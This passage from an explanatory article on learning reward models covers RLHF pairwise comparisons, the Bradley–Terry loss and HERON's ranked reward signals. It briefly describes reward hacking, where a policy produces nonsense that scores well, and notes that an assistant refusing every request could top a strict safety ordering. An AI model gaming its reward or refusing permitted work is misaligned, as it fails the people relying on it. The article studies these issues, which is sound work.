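# Alternatives to pairwise human preference data for learning reward models

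## How a reward model is learned from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. For a robot, the states might be joint angles and the actions motor commands. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt together with the response.

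A video game's rules define its reward, but in most other tasks someone has to specify the reward, which is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and there is no obvious formula for a well-scrambled egg, though most people know one when they see it. A person can't score every attempt either, because training may take thousands of hours. Developers instead train a reward model, a learned function (usually a neural network) that assigns a number to a trajectory. They fit it to a modest number of human judgements, then use it to score everything the policy does. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it most often relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person judges which of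 two trajectories is better.

### The procedure

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy.

The policy first produces two outputs. These were video clips of one to two seconds in Christiano and colleagues' work, and for language models they are two responses to the same prompt. An annotator, either a person or a model standing in for one, picks the better output. Many interfaces also allow a tie. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the annotator felt unable to compare. They trained several reward models and sent annotators the pairs on which those models disagreed most, a method they call crude.

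The developers then adjust the reward model until its scores agree with the annotators' choices as well as possible. For language models, the reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single score (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

Then the policy trains on that score. In the language-model version it typically maximises

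average of [ r(x, y) ] − β × (distance of the policy from the model it started as)

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model and β a constant that the developers set. The second term is there because the reward model has only seen outputs of a certain kind, and its scores become unreliable further away. Without the penalty, Casper and colleagues note, language models often end up producing nonsense that scores well. This is a case of reward hacking: raising the reward model's score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Fresh comparisons help too, and so developers usually go round the loop several times, asking annotators about the outputs of the newest policy.

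The reward model is trained to put pairs in the right order, but the policy is then trained to maximize the reward it assigns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this mismatch can lead to policies that fall short of the best available, even when the reward model fits its comparisons well.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Fitting requires some assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two outputs. The Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that an annotator prefers A to

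P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The second form is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict the odds of a win. When the reward model scores single steps, as in robotics, r(A) is the sum over all the steps in the clip, so one answer has to inform the rewards for many actions.

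To fit the rewards, the developers minimise the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen ≻ rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently gives response A a score of 0.2 and response B a score of 0.5, and the annotator picks A. The difference is −0.3, so the model gave that choice a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the loss falls to 0.31 when A leads by 1 and 0.13 when it leads by 2. The strength of each push is one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so it drops from 0.57 at the start to 0.27 at a lead of 1 and 0.12 at a lead of 2. Comparisons that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore barely change it. For a tie, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible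 choices, and it is lowest when the scores are equal.

If 100 annotators saw the same pair and 73 chose A, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards would be almost exactly 1. If all 100 chose A, there would be no best fit, because a larger difference would always lower the loss further. The same is true of a pair that only one annotator judged. In practice, the network has to fit thousands of other comparisons with the same parameters, which limits the difference, and developers add restraints of their own. Lambert describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice.

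Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to average zero. For language models, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss leaves each prompt with its own arbitrary zero point. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

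Under the formula, the chance of a mistake also falls toward zero as the difference in reward grows. But people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. With a difference of 2, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the higher-reward option is then 84% instead of 88%, and it never exceeds 95%, however large the difference.

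*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses the 2017 set-up as the standard framework, with the same formula and loss.

### What one answer leaves out

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, so it leaves out much of what the annotator knows.

A pairwise comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of responses. The first pair is identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one response, while the second sets sound health information against dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements the same importance. The model infers the size of a difference from how often people choose one response over the other, which measures agreement and may have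 little to do with the stakes. Most datasets hold only one comparison per pair, so the network has to estimate even that frequency from similar pairs.

Casper and colleagues give an example in which pairwise comparisons favor the type of output with the lower average value. Outputs of type A are always worth 1 to the annotator. Outputs of type B are worth 10, but the annotator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise judges them to be worth nothing. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward for A is about 0.4 higher than for B, even though the annotator's own valuations average 1 for A and 4 for B.

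A pairwise label does not record why the annotator preferred a response. The label is the same whether the response was chosen for being correct, shorter or more polite. For this reason, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) describes binary labels as ambiguous across factual, stylistic and safety dimensions. The reward model learns whatever features separate the chosen outputs from the rejected ones. If the correct responses in the data also tend to be long, the model may partly reward length instead of correctness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this kind of misattribution as a consequence of how little information each label carries.

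A pairwise comparison doesn't record whether either response is good. Suppose an annotator is shown two answers to the question of how many moons Mars has, one saying three and the other seventeen. The correct answer is two, but an annotator who has to choose will probably choose three, and the dataset will record this comparison in the same way as one in which the chosen answer was correct. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown. A reward model can still learn from such a pair that three is better than seventeen, but not that three is wrong.

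### Why pairs became standard all the same

Researchers chose pairwise comparisons over absolute scores mainly for reliability. Christiano and colleagues wrote that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Later accounts repeat the argument, including the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which introduces pairwise comparisons as the way to handle inconsistent reward values. A person who gives a response 7 out of 10 is judging it against some standard, perhaps the last few responses they read, and that standard shifts as the policy improves. In a pairwise comparison, they judge it against the other response on the screen. Casper and colleagues add that scoring takes more mental effort and that annotators often have no clear idea how to put a number on success.

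*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the wide use of comparisons to an assumption among researchers that they are easier to give. How far this assumption holds has to be measured, and the answer may well differ between comparing two-second clips of a walking robot and comparing two long answers to a legal question.

Comparing responses is also easier for people than demonstrating the right behaviour themselves. Many people can tell a good poem from a bad one but can't write a good one. Pairwise data is convenient too, because the loss takes one line of code and the tools are built for pairs. Richer answers therefore tend to be reduced to pairs. For example, some annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", and the developers then keep only which response was preferred.

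### Pairwise labels and pairwise loss

A pairwise label is a person's judgement comparing two outputs, while a pairwise loss is a formula for fitting a reward model to pairs. A method can use no pairwise human labels and still train with a pairwise loss.

Comparison pairs can also be built from ratings, where annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5. The developers pair the highest-rated response to each prompt with a lower-rated one, mark the first as chosen and the second as rejected, and train with the Bradley–Terry loss. This discards the size of the rating gap, so a pair rated 5 and 2 counts the same as a pair rated 5 and 4. In mathematics, the pairs can come from an answer key, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Lambert notes that building pairs in these ways has caused confusion over names, since some authors took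 the result for a new type of reward model when it is still a Bradley–Terry model.

A reward model can also be learned from pairs of responses without a logistic function. Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better of two responses, then fit the difference in rewards to that amount by squared error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the pairs and the logistic loss but trains the policy on them directly, so the reward is only implicit in the probabilities that the policy gives to its responses (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025).

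"An alternative to pairwise preferences" can mean several things, and a claim about one part of a method may not apply to another. For example, a cheaper source of labels doesn't change the assumptions in the loss, and a better loss can't recover information that nobody collected. It is therefore useful to compare methods by what the labeler is asked, who or what the labeler is, and how the answers are turned into a reward.

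| Method | What it asks | Who or what answers | How the answer becomes a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure | Which of these two is better? | A person | Bradley–Terry loss |
| AI feedback | Which of these two is better? | A language model acting as judge | Bradley–Terry loss |
| Pairs built from ratings | How good is this, from 1 to 5? | A person or a model | Higher-rated response becomes "chosen", then Bradley–Terry loss |
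| Pairs built from checks | Is this solution correct? | An answer key or a program | Correct solution becomes "chosen", then Bradley–Terry loss |
| Outcome reward model | Is this solution correct? | An answer key or a program | Cross-entropy on "correct" or "incorrect", with no pairs |
| Priced comparison | How much would you pay for the better one? | A person | Squared error on the stated sum |

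The source of the answers deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Many published tests of new methods use simulated feedback, in which the researchers already know the true reward function and a program uses it to compute the answers a person would supposedly give. These answers contain no errors from fatigue or misreading unless the researchers program them in.

### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

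Ordinal feedback, such as "A is better than B" or a ranking of ten responses from best to worst, gives only an order. Any set of rewards that keeps this order fits the feedback equally well. For three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit as well as 0, 1 and 50.

Cardinal feedback gives differences in reward whose sizes can be compared. Whitfill and Slocum require that an improvement of 5 be worth exactly five improvements of 1. Adding the same constant to every reward or changing the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves the ratios between these differences.

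Sources disagree about whether ratings count as cardinal feedback. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* classifies them as cardinal because they express how good an output is and can be compared across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum object that the points on an ordinary five-point scale have no such meaning. Under the stricter definition, a rating is cardinal only if the step from 1 to 2 represents the same increase in quality as the step from 4 to 5, and annotators rarely receive instructions that would make the steps equal.

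A policy is trained to maximise average reward, so the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order, even when the rewards were learned from comparisons. For example, a robot might have to choose between a safe route with a reward of 1 and a shortcut that fails half the time, with a reward of 0 for failure. If success on the shortcut is worth 3, its average reward is 1.5 and the robot should take it, but if success is worth only 1.5, the average is 0.75 and the robot should take the safe route. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases, so an annotator who reports only the order hasn't given enough information to choose a route. The sizes of the rewards have to come from the Bradley–Terry assumption or from a different kind of question.

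## Learning a reward from a ranking of its components

In many tasks, a computer can measure several things that people care about. A traffic simulator can count the cars in each queue, and a test suite can count the tests a program passes. These measurements are feedback signals, and the difficulty is combining them into one reward. Developers usually take a weighted sum of the signals, train a policy on it, see how the policy behaves and then adjust the weights.

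HERON (hierarchical preference-based reinforcement learning) only needs a person to rank the reward signals by importance. A program uses the ranking to decide which of two trajectories is better, and a reward model learns from those decisions. Bukharin, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Weak Preference Feedback* (2023). They revised it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (2024), and the published version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (2025).

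HERON still trains on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, but no person compares trajectories. People contribute only a ranking of the signals, which contains very little information. Six signals can be ordered in 720 ways, so a ranking of six carries at most 9.5 bits, about as much as ten pairwise comparisons. The rest of the information in the learned reward has to come from the signals.

### From a ranking to labels

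The procedure starts with a batch of trajectories from some policy. This can be a random policy, one that imitates experts, or one that developers have already trained on a handcrafted reward. The program adds up each signal over all the steps of a trajectory. Write z₁ for the total of the most important signal, z₂ for the next, and so on, with signs that make higher always better (queue length, for instance, enters as a negative number). To compare trajectories A and B, the program starts at level l = 1 and applies this rule:

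- A wins if z_l(A) > z_l(B) + δ_l
- B wins if z_l(B) > z_l(A) + δ_l
- otherwise A and B tie at this level, and the program moves on to level l + 1

Two trajectories count as tied on a signal if they differ by less than the margin δ_l, which Bukharin and colleagues set to one standard deviation of the signal over the collected trajectories. The program discards pairs that tie on every signal, though keeping them as ties made almost no difference to training.

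Here is an invented pair from a traffic-light task with three ranked signals.

| Signal, most important first | A | B | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in queues | 40 | 46 | 10 | Tie |
| Total waiting time (seconds) | 300 | 240 | 45 | B wins |
| Cars that got through | 60 | 52 | 6 | Not compared |

A's queues are shorter by 6 cars, which is within the margin of 10, so the queues count as tied. B's waiting time is 60 seconds lower, which is more than the margin of 45, so B wins. The program never reaches the third signal, on which A has a clear lead. The result for this pair depends heavily on the margin, since A would have won at the first level with a queue margin of 5.

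The pair then goes into the training data with B as the chosen trajectory, and the reward model is trained on it just as it would be on a human-labeled pair. If the reward model starts out as a pre-trained language model, it also uses some knowledge from pre-training.

The label doesn't record how B won. A win on the last signal counts the same as a win on the first, and a lead of 1.1 standard deviations counts the same as a lead of five. As in any Bradley–Terry model, the size of a trajectory's reward depends on how often it beats the others. The result is a smooth score that a policy may still be able to raise by accepting slightly longer queues in return for a large improvement elsewhere. Bukharin and colleagues suggest treating wins at higher levels as stronger preferences, but leave this for future work.

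If the top-ranked signal follows a bell curve, two random trajectories fall within one standard deviation of each other about 52% of the time, and the program moves on to the second signal. With six unrelated signals of this kind, the first would settle 48% of pairs, the second 25% and the third 13%, and 2% would tie on everything. In their traffic task, Bukharin and colleagues found that each level settled a roughly similar share of pairs, so the lower-ranked signals had more influence there than this calculation suggests. When a signal takes only a few values, a small change in its standard deviation can change whether it settles many of the pairs. On a rating from 0 to 4, for example, a one-point difference settles the pair if the standard deviation is 0.9, but not if it is 1.1.

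The reward model's accuracy also dropped sharply when the policy changed from random to trained behaviour, so in tasks without a good starting policy the researchers repeatedly labelled new trajectories and updated the model.

### The weighted sum and the problem of scale

For traffic lights, Bukharin and colleagues take this weighted sum from earlier research:

reward = −0.5 × queue length − 0.5 × waiting time − 0.5 × delay − 0.25 × emergency stops − light changes + cars through

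A weight of 0.5 is meaningful only for a particular unit. Suppose A and B in the table are equal on delay, emergency stops and light changes, so that those components can be left out. With waiting time in seconds, A gets −110 and B gets −91, so B is better. With waiting time in minutes, A gets 37.5 and B gets 27, so A is better, although the traffic is the same.

HERON's label stays the same when the unit changes from seconds to minutes, because the 60-second difference becomes 1 minute and the 45-second margin becomes 0.75. Multiplying a signal by any positive number scales both the difference and the standard deviation that sets the margin, and adding a constant changes neither. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this robustness to the labels, which take the same few values at any scale, but it also depends on the choice of margin. With a fixed margin of 45, the switch to minutes would have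 turned B's win into a tie. The robustness is also limited to changes of unit. A few gridlocked trajectories in the batch would raise the standard deviation, which could turn some wins into ties.

A weighted sum can also avoid the unit problem if developers first standardise each signal by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Bukharin and colleagues normalise the signals in their main baseline. They also build HERON's ranking into this baseline by setting the weight of the i-th ranked signal to βⁱ and tuning β. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

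The two methods can still disagree. A leads by 0.6 standard deviations on queues, trails by 1.33 on waiting time and leads by 1.33 on cars through. With β = 0.5, A wins the weighted sum by 0.13, and it would win for any β between 0 and 1. The sum counts A's small lead on queues and its larger lead on cars through, both of which HERON ignores. HERON is right to ignore the lead on queues only if a difference of six cars is noise.

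HERON and a weighted sum also handle overlapping signals differently. If a developer adds a second signal that measures almost the same thing as the first, a weighted sum counts that thing twice. In HERON, an exact copy ranked second would tie on every pair that the original left tied, so it would never determine which response is preferred.

Developers now often train language models on several rewards at once, and differences in scale between those rewards are still a practical problem. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes adding yes-or-no checks to the scores of a reward model. The rewards with a larger numerical range dominate the total, while critical rewards with a small range have little effect on training. The paper standardises each reward with an average and a standard deviation that are measured once and then frozen, because both fluctuate strongly early in training.

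Other remedies concern group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. GRPO adds up the rewards and divides by the standard deviation of the total. In a worked example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of that total because its numbers are larger. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, but this does not correct for overlap between rewards. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on the sum.

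Standardising the components can correct for differences in scale, so these differences are not necessarily a reason to use HERON. The case for HERON would be stronger if it produced better policies than a weighted sum of standardised components whose weights follow the same ranking.

### Traffic lights

The traffic experiment simulated four intersections in a two-by-two grid, with a separate controller at each. Cars entered every incoming lane at 700 an hour. Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with the standardised weighted sum and with ensembles, which train one policy per signal and combine their choices. They also trained a policy directly on the six-signal formula above as the benchmark for every method.

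HERON's policies scored highest, and its lead over each alternative was statistically significant (p < 0.005). The researchers suggest that a weighted sum can obscure a large change in one signal, which HERON can still detect.

Surprisingly, HERON beat the policy trained directly on the evaluation reward. Direct training aims for the policy that scores highest on that reward, so it must have fallen short in the time available, three episodes of 3,000 steps. Bukharin and colleagues plausibly suggest that HERON's learned reward is smoother and easier to learn from. The result is therefore good evidence that HERON's reward is useful for training, but weak evidence that a ranking captures what traffic planners want. The evaluation reward is a weighted sum that someone chose, and it gives queue length, waiting time and delay the same weight. Bukharin and colleagues, however, justify using a hierarchy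 for traffic on the grounds that queue length matters far more than the others.

The researchers kept the number of cars let through in first place and moved queue length, waiting time or delay up to second. As expected, each policy did much better on the signal they had moved up. In the 2023 version of this test, all the policies let a similar number of cars through, but waiting time stayed stable only when it ranked second.

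Bukharin and colleagues also tried ranking other signals first. Most of these rankings still beat the weighted sum, but performance became unstable when waiting time was ranked low, because a policy could then leave some cars standing for a long time. They say the designer can easily account for this, which is probably true, but someone has to notice the stranded cars and correct the ranking. HERON is meant to reduce this kind of trial and error.

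In the robustness test, the researchers changed the cars' speed halfway through training, from 35 miles an hour to 25, 30, 40 or 45. HERON reached a high reward in all four cases. The weighted sum was sensitive to the change at its usual learning rate (the size of each training update). A rate 100 times smaller made it steadier but slower and worse overall.

Bukharin and colleagues attribute HERON's result to its insensitivity to scale. But a new speed limit changes how traffic flows as well as the size of the signals, and HERON's reward model was also learning from new trajectories during training. Separating these explanations would require comparing HERON with a weighted sum whose normalisation is also updated after the change, but the paper compares HERON only with the two learning rates.

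### Code generation

Most programs that a weak model writes fail at least one test, so a reward for passing every test is almost never given. CodeRL, a 2022 system, addresses this with four hand-set rewards: −1 if the program doesn't compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it fails a test and +1 if it passes them all. PPOCoder, a later system, adds a bonus for programs whose structure resembles an expert's solution. Bukharin and colleagues tested a simplified version of PPOCoder's reward because the full version had too many signals to tune.

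HERON's ranking put the share of tests passed first, then the type of error, then similarity to expert solutions. The policy was CodeT5+, a small language model for code, and the reward model was a smaller model from the same family, with 220 million parameters. Each method was tested on 5,000 Python programming problems from APPS, with 200 programs per problem. Pass@K is the percentage of problems solved within K attempts.

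| Measure | HERON | CodeRL | PPOCoder (simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| Pass@5 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| Pass@10 | 5.71 | 5.57 | 4.19 |
| Pass@20 | 7.49 | 7.26 | 5.50 |
| Pass@50 | 10.19 | 9.81 | 7.62 |

HERON leads in every row, but not by much. Its lead over CodeRL is 19 problems out of 5,000 at 50 attempts and less than one problem at one attempt. The lead is statistically significant only for larger numbers of attempts (K), and it comes mostly from the easier tasks. At 50 attempts, HERON solved 24.6% of the introductory problems and CodeRL 23.7%, but on competition problems they solved 4.53% and 4.51%. On MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems that the researchers didn't train on, HERON solved 7.40% at the first attempt and CodeRL 6.58%.

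The first version of the paper used an older model, CodeT5-large, and its results were more mixed. CodeRL scored higher with one attempt (1.37% against 1.28%) and with five, while HERON scored higher with ten or more. Bukharin and colleagues thought that HERON gave credit to programs that failed some tests but looked promising, so the policy kept trying a wider range of approaches. This helps with many attempts but can hurt with only one.

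The revised paper also reports results for programs that first pass the example tests in the prompt, where HERON leads at every K. However, the figures in that table for HERON, CodeRL and PPOCoder are identical to those the 2023 version gave for CodeT5-large. They seem to be carried over from the older model, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The code reward didn't come from the ranking alone. After training the reward model, the researchers multiplied its score by α³ for a program that passes all the tests, α² for one that fails a test and α for one that produces an error. They tried α = 1, 2 and 3; with α = 3, the factors are 27, 9 and 3. The multiplier brings back hand-set reward sizes, which a ranking is supposed to make unnecessary. Its effect also depends on where zero lies, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary. If a program has a negative score, a larger factor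 makes the score worse. In the 2023 experiments, HERON did at least as well as the handcrafted reward for every α they tried, so the multiplier probably isn't responsible for the whole result.

### Language-model alignment

HelpSteer is a public dataset of responses rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Bukharin and colleagues ranked the qualities in the order correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and used the ranking to label pairs of responses. They then trained Microsoft's small model Phi-2 directly on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained it on weighted sums of the same ratings, once with equal weights and once with weights that decrease down the ranking.

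Three reward models and Claude 3 Sonnet then judged each resulting model against the version of Phi-2 that all the training started from. HERON won 64.57% of these comparisons on average, compared with 57.06% for the shrinking weights and 56.08% for the equal weights. All four judges put HERON first, with win rates between 63% and 66%.

This is the paper's largest gain over a weighted sum, but it is the hardest to interpret. The weighted sums used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the comparison changes the training algorithm as well as the reward. Running DPO on pairs labelled by the weighted sum would have isolated the effect of the reward, and so would running REINFORCE on a reward model fitted to HERON's labels. Without either experiment, we can't tell how much of the 7.5-point gain came from the ranking. The gain is also hard to interpret because the Claude judge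 was asked for the most correct, helpful and harmless response, and correctness and helpfulness are the top two criteria in HERON's ranking.

The experiment doesn't show that using a ranking saves human labour. HelpSteer's signals are human ratings, five for every response, whereas a pairwise comparison takes one judgement for two responses. Once such ratings exist, combining them with a ranking takes little extra work.

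### Robot control

The last experiments used four simulated control tasks whose signals have no obvious order. Each task comes with a known reward, again a weighted sum, which Bukharin and colleagues used to score the policies.

| Training reward | Ant | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known reward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum with tuned β | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
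| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

HERON was clearly better than the tuned weighted sum on Ant, a four-legged robot, and somewhat better on Hopper, which has one leg. The two were practically equal on Half-Cheetah and Pendulum. Half-Cheetah has only two signals, progress and power use, so the ranking conveys only that progress matters more. That apparently isn't enough to train a policy to run well, since a policy trained on the two signals in the right proportions scored about 50% higher.

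For Pendulum and a task called Mountain Car, the 2023 paper also drew on the known reward, ranking the signals by the size of their weights in it. Someone working on a new task would not have these weights.

### Costs

Training with HERON took 25% longer on average than training with a weighted sum, mainly because of the reward model. Comparing trajectories takes almost no time. HERON saves time overall by needing fewer training runs to find a good reward. For traffic lights, Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with a Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next set of weights and had no ranking to start from. The search found good policies but needed 5 to 15 times as many runs. If each HERON run takes 1.25 times as long, the search takes 4 to 12 times as much training time in total.

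HERON kept most of this advantage when the person knew which three signals mattered most but not their order. Three signals have only six possible orders, so trying them all is feasible. HERON worked well with any margin from zero to two standard deviations, but the weighted sum was very sensitive to β and to how the researchers normalised the signals.

These figures compare HERON with other ways of combining signals, and none of the experiments includes a policy trained on real human comparisons. In the closest test, on Pendulum, HERON did as well as a reward model trained on simulated feedback, though the researchers warn that this won't hold in every task. They argue that a weighted sum is the right baseline because HERON is meant for projects that can't afford human comparisons, and they accept that human judgements are more informative. That is reasonable, but it means the results can't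 show whether a ranking is a good substitute for asking people.

### Later work and stated limits

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments as of late 2026. The models in the language and code experiments were small even when the papers came out, and a 10% success rate with fifty attempts is far below what current models achieve. The results are best read as a demonstration of the idea. Several newer projects have tried similar approaches.

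*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) cites HERON but replaces its fixed rule with a language model. Given the priorities in words, the model reads descriptions of two traffic situations and picks the better one. In a simulated intersection where the goals were to let more cars through and to cut emissions, the resulting policy did better than policies trained on either goal alone. A weighted sum of the two goals, with the best of nine weights, did slightly better still. Its throughput was similar, but its emissions were about 60 grams a second, compared with 65 for the language model's policy.

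Each run used about 20,000 labels, at a cost of 10 to 20 cents. The language model was unsure about 44% of the pairs, and the researchers dropped these, much as HERON drops its ties. Written instructions can also express how strong a priority is, which a ranking can't. With no priority in the instructions, traffic split almost equally between the two directions. With instructions to prioritize north–south traffic because of buses, its share rose to 58%, and with instructions to ensure high north–south throughput for possible emergency vehicles, it rose to 77%.

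Some evidence supports the premise that the order of the signals carries most of the information. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on a weighted sum of learned scores for speed tracking, stability and smoothness. Quite different weights on speed and stability led to similar final performance, but a large weight on smoothness, the least important of the three, made it much worse. They conclude that it is enough to give the more influential criteria larger weights. However, the weights they used still differed by terrain, with smoothness weighted more heavily on stairs than on flat ground.

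*VeruSteer* (2026) uses the same type of ordered rule to train a model that chooses what to repair next in a program that has to pass Verus, a tool that checks proofs of correctness. A repair attempt that ends in a verified program ranks above one that doesn't. Successful attempts are ranked by how few rounds they took, and failed attempts by how much progress they made. Attempts that tie under this rule don't form a training pair. The rule needs no margins, probably because its criteria are easy to count.

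Sparse rewards, which HERON addressed in code, have become a more common problem because developers increasingly train reasoning models on checkers that return only 0 or 1. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out that such checkers often give no credit for partly correct answers, so they combine the checker with a reward model's continuous score. One could also learn the components' order of importance from data. Li (2025) fitted decision trees to the five human ratings in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, to see how various language models choose between two responses.

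Bukharin and colleagues (2023) say that HERON needs several signals that are easy to measure and a person who can rank them. If the signals miss something important, no ranking can recover it, and for such cases they recommend human comparisons despite the cost. They also suggest combining the two, with a human judgement as the first level of the tree and automatic signals such as unit tests to break ties.

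The main limitation they name is that some signals may be equally important, so no ranking of them is right. They propose randomly swapping the order of such signals from one comparison to the next. Over many pairs, each signal would come first about equally often, and the reward model would learn something like a compromise between the two orders. They haven't tested this.

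## When a strict order of priorities fits and when it fails

In HERON's ranking, a clear lead on one signal outweighs any lead on the signals below it. This suits some goals but badly misrepresents others.

In a lexicographic order, a lower priority matters only when all higher priorities are tied. Dictionaries sort words this way, so the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Formally, outcome x beats outcome y if x is higher on some signal i and the two are exactly equal on every signal ranked above i. HERON adds margins, so close values count as ties too.

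### Four ways to put safety first

Weighted sums, constraints and pass/fail gates can also favour one goal over another, but they differ from a lexicographic order. Suppose a medical assistant gives two answers. Answer A scores 0.90 on safety and 0.20 on helpfulness, while answer B scores 0.85 on safety and 0.90 on helpfulness. The developers want a safety score of at least 0.95.

| Rule | How it decides | Verdict |
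|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | Compare safety, and use helpfulness only to break a tie | A wins |
| Weighted sum | Add the two scores with equal weights | B wins, 1.75 to 1.10 |
| Constraint | Take the most helpful answer with safety of at least 0.95 | Neither is allowed |
| Pass/fail gate | Reward is the helpfulness score if safety is at least 0.95, otherwise 0 | Tie at 0 |

Under the constraint, the developers have no answer and must keep looking. The gate does produce a score for training, but it is the same for both answers, so the policy can't learn that A came closer. With a threshold of 0.80, B would win under both the constraint and the gate. A would still win under the lexicographic order, which has no threshold.

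Capping the top-priority signal turns a lexicographic order into a kind of constraint. If safety above 0.80 earns no extra credit, A and B tie on safety and B wins on helpfulness. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) treats constraints of this kind as a special case of lexicographic priorities.

The argument for strict priority is that a policy shouldn't be able to make up for a safety failure with good style. A strict order prevents this, whereas a weighted sum lets a large enough gain in style offset any loss in safety. Training on the sum favors the easiest way to raise it, and polishing style is usually easier than fixing a safety problem.

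A strict order that puts safety above helpfulness prefers an answer with safety 0.901 and helpfulness 0 to one with safety 0.900 and helpfulness 1. Hardly anyone wants that, and a difference of 0.001 may well be measurement noise. Exact ties are rare when the top signal is finely measured, so the lower priorities would almost never matter. An assistant that refused every request could rank first by being very slightly safer.

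### Why one number can't represent the order

No single-number reward can reproduce a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities. This result is usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954.

A neural network can't match this order exactly, because its output changes continuously with its input. Suppose a network's reward r did match it. The outcome (0.5, 1) ranks below (0.5 + e, 0) for any positive e, so r(0.5, 1) must be less than r(0.5 + e, 0). As e shrinks to zero, r(0.5 + e, 0) approaches r(0.5, 0), so r(0.5, 1) can't be higher than r(0.5, 0). But the order puts (0.5, 1) above (0.5, 0), which is a contradiction.

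Even a discontinuous reward can't represent this order. For each value x of the top quantity, there would have to be a gap between r(x, 0) and r(x, 1). Gaps for different values of x couldn't overlap, because every outcome with a higher x must score above every outcome with a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every real number x would have its own fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

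A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order of priorities when the signals take only a few values. If the second signal runs from 0 to 4 in whole steps, 5 × first + second reproduces the order exactly, because one step on the first signal adds 5 and the second signal can add at most 4. But the weights grow quickly with the number of signals. Five ratings from 0 to 4, like those in HelpSteer, need weights of 625, 125, 25, 5 and 1. An error of 1% of the full range would then be about 31 points, more than the bottom two ratings can contribute together. In practice, a reward model trained on lexicographic labels only approximates the order, so HERON's learned reward may still allow trade-offs between signals.

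### How margins create cycles

Margins can produce preferences that don't form an order. With margins of 1 on the first signal and 0.5 on the second, the outcomes A = (0, 2), B = (0.6, 1) and C = (1.2, 0) form a cycle, because A beats B and B beats C on the second signal, while C beats A on the first.

- A beats B. They differ by 0.6 on the first signal, which is a tie, and A leads by 1 on the second.
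- B beats C for the same reason.
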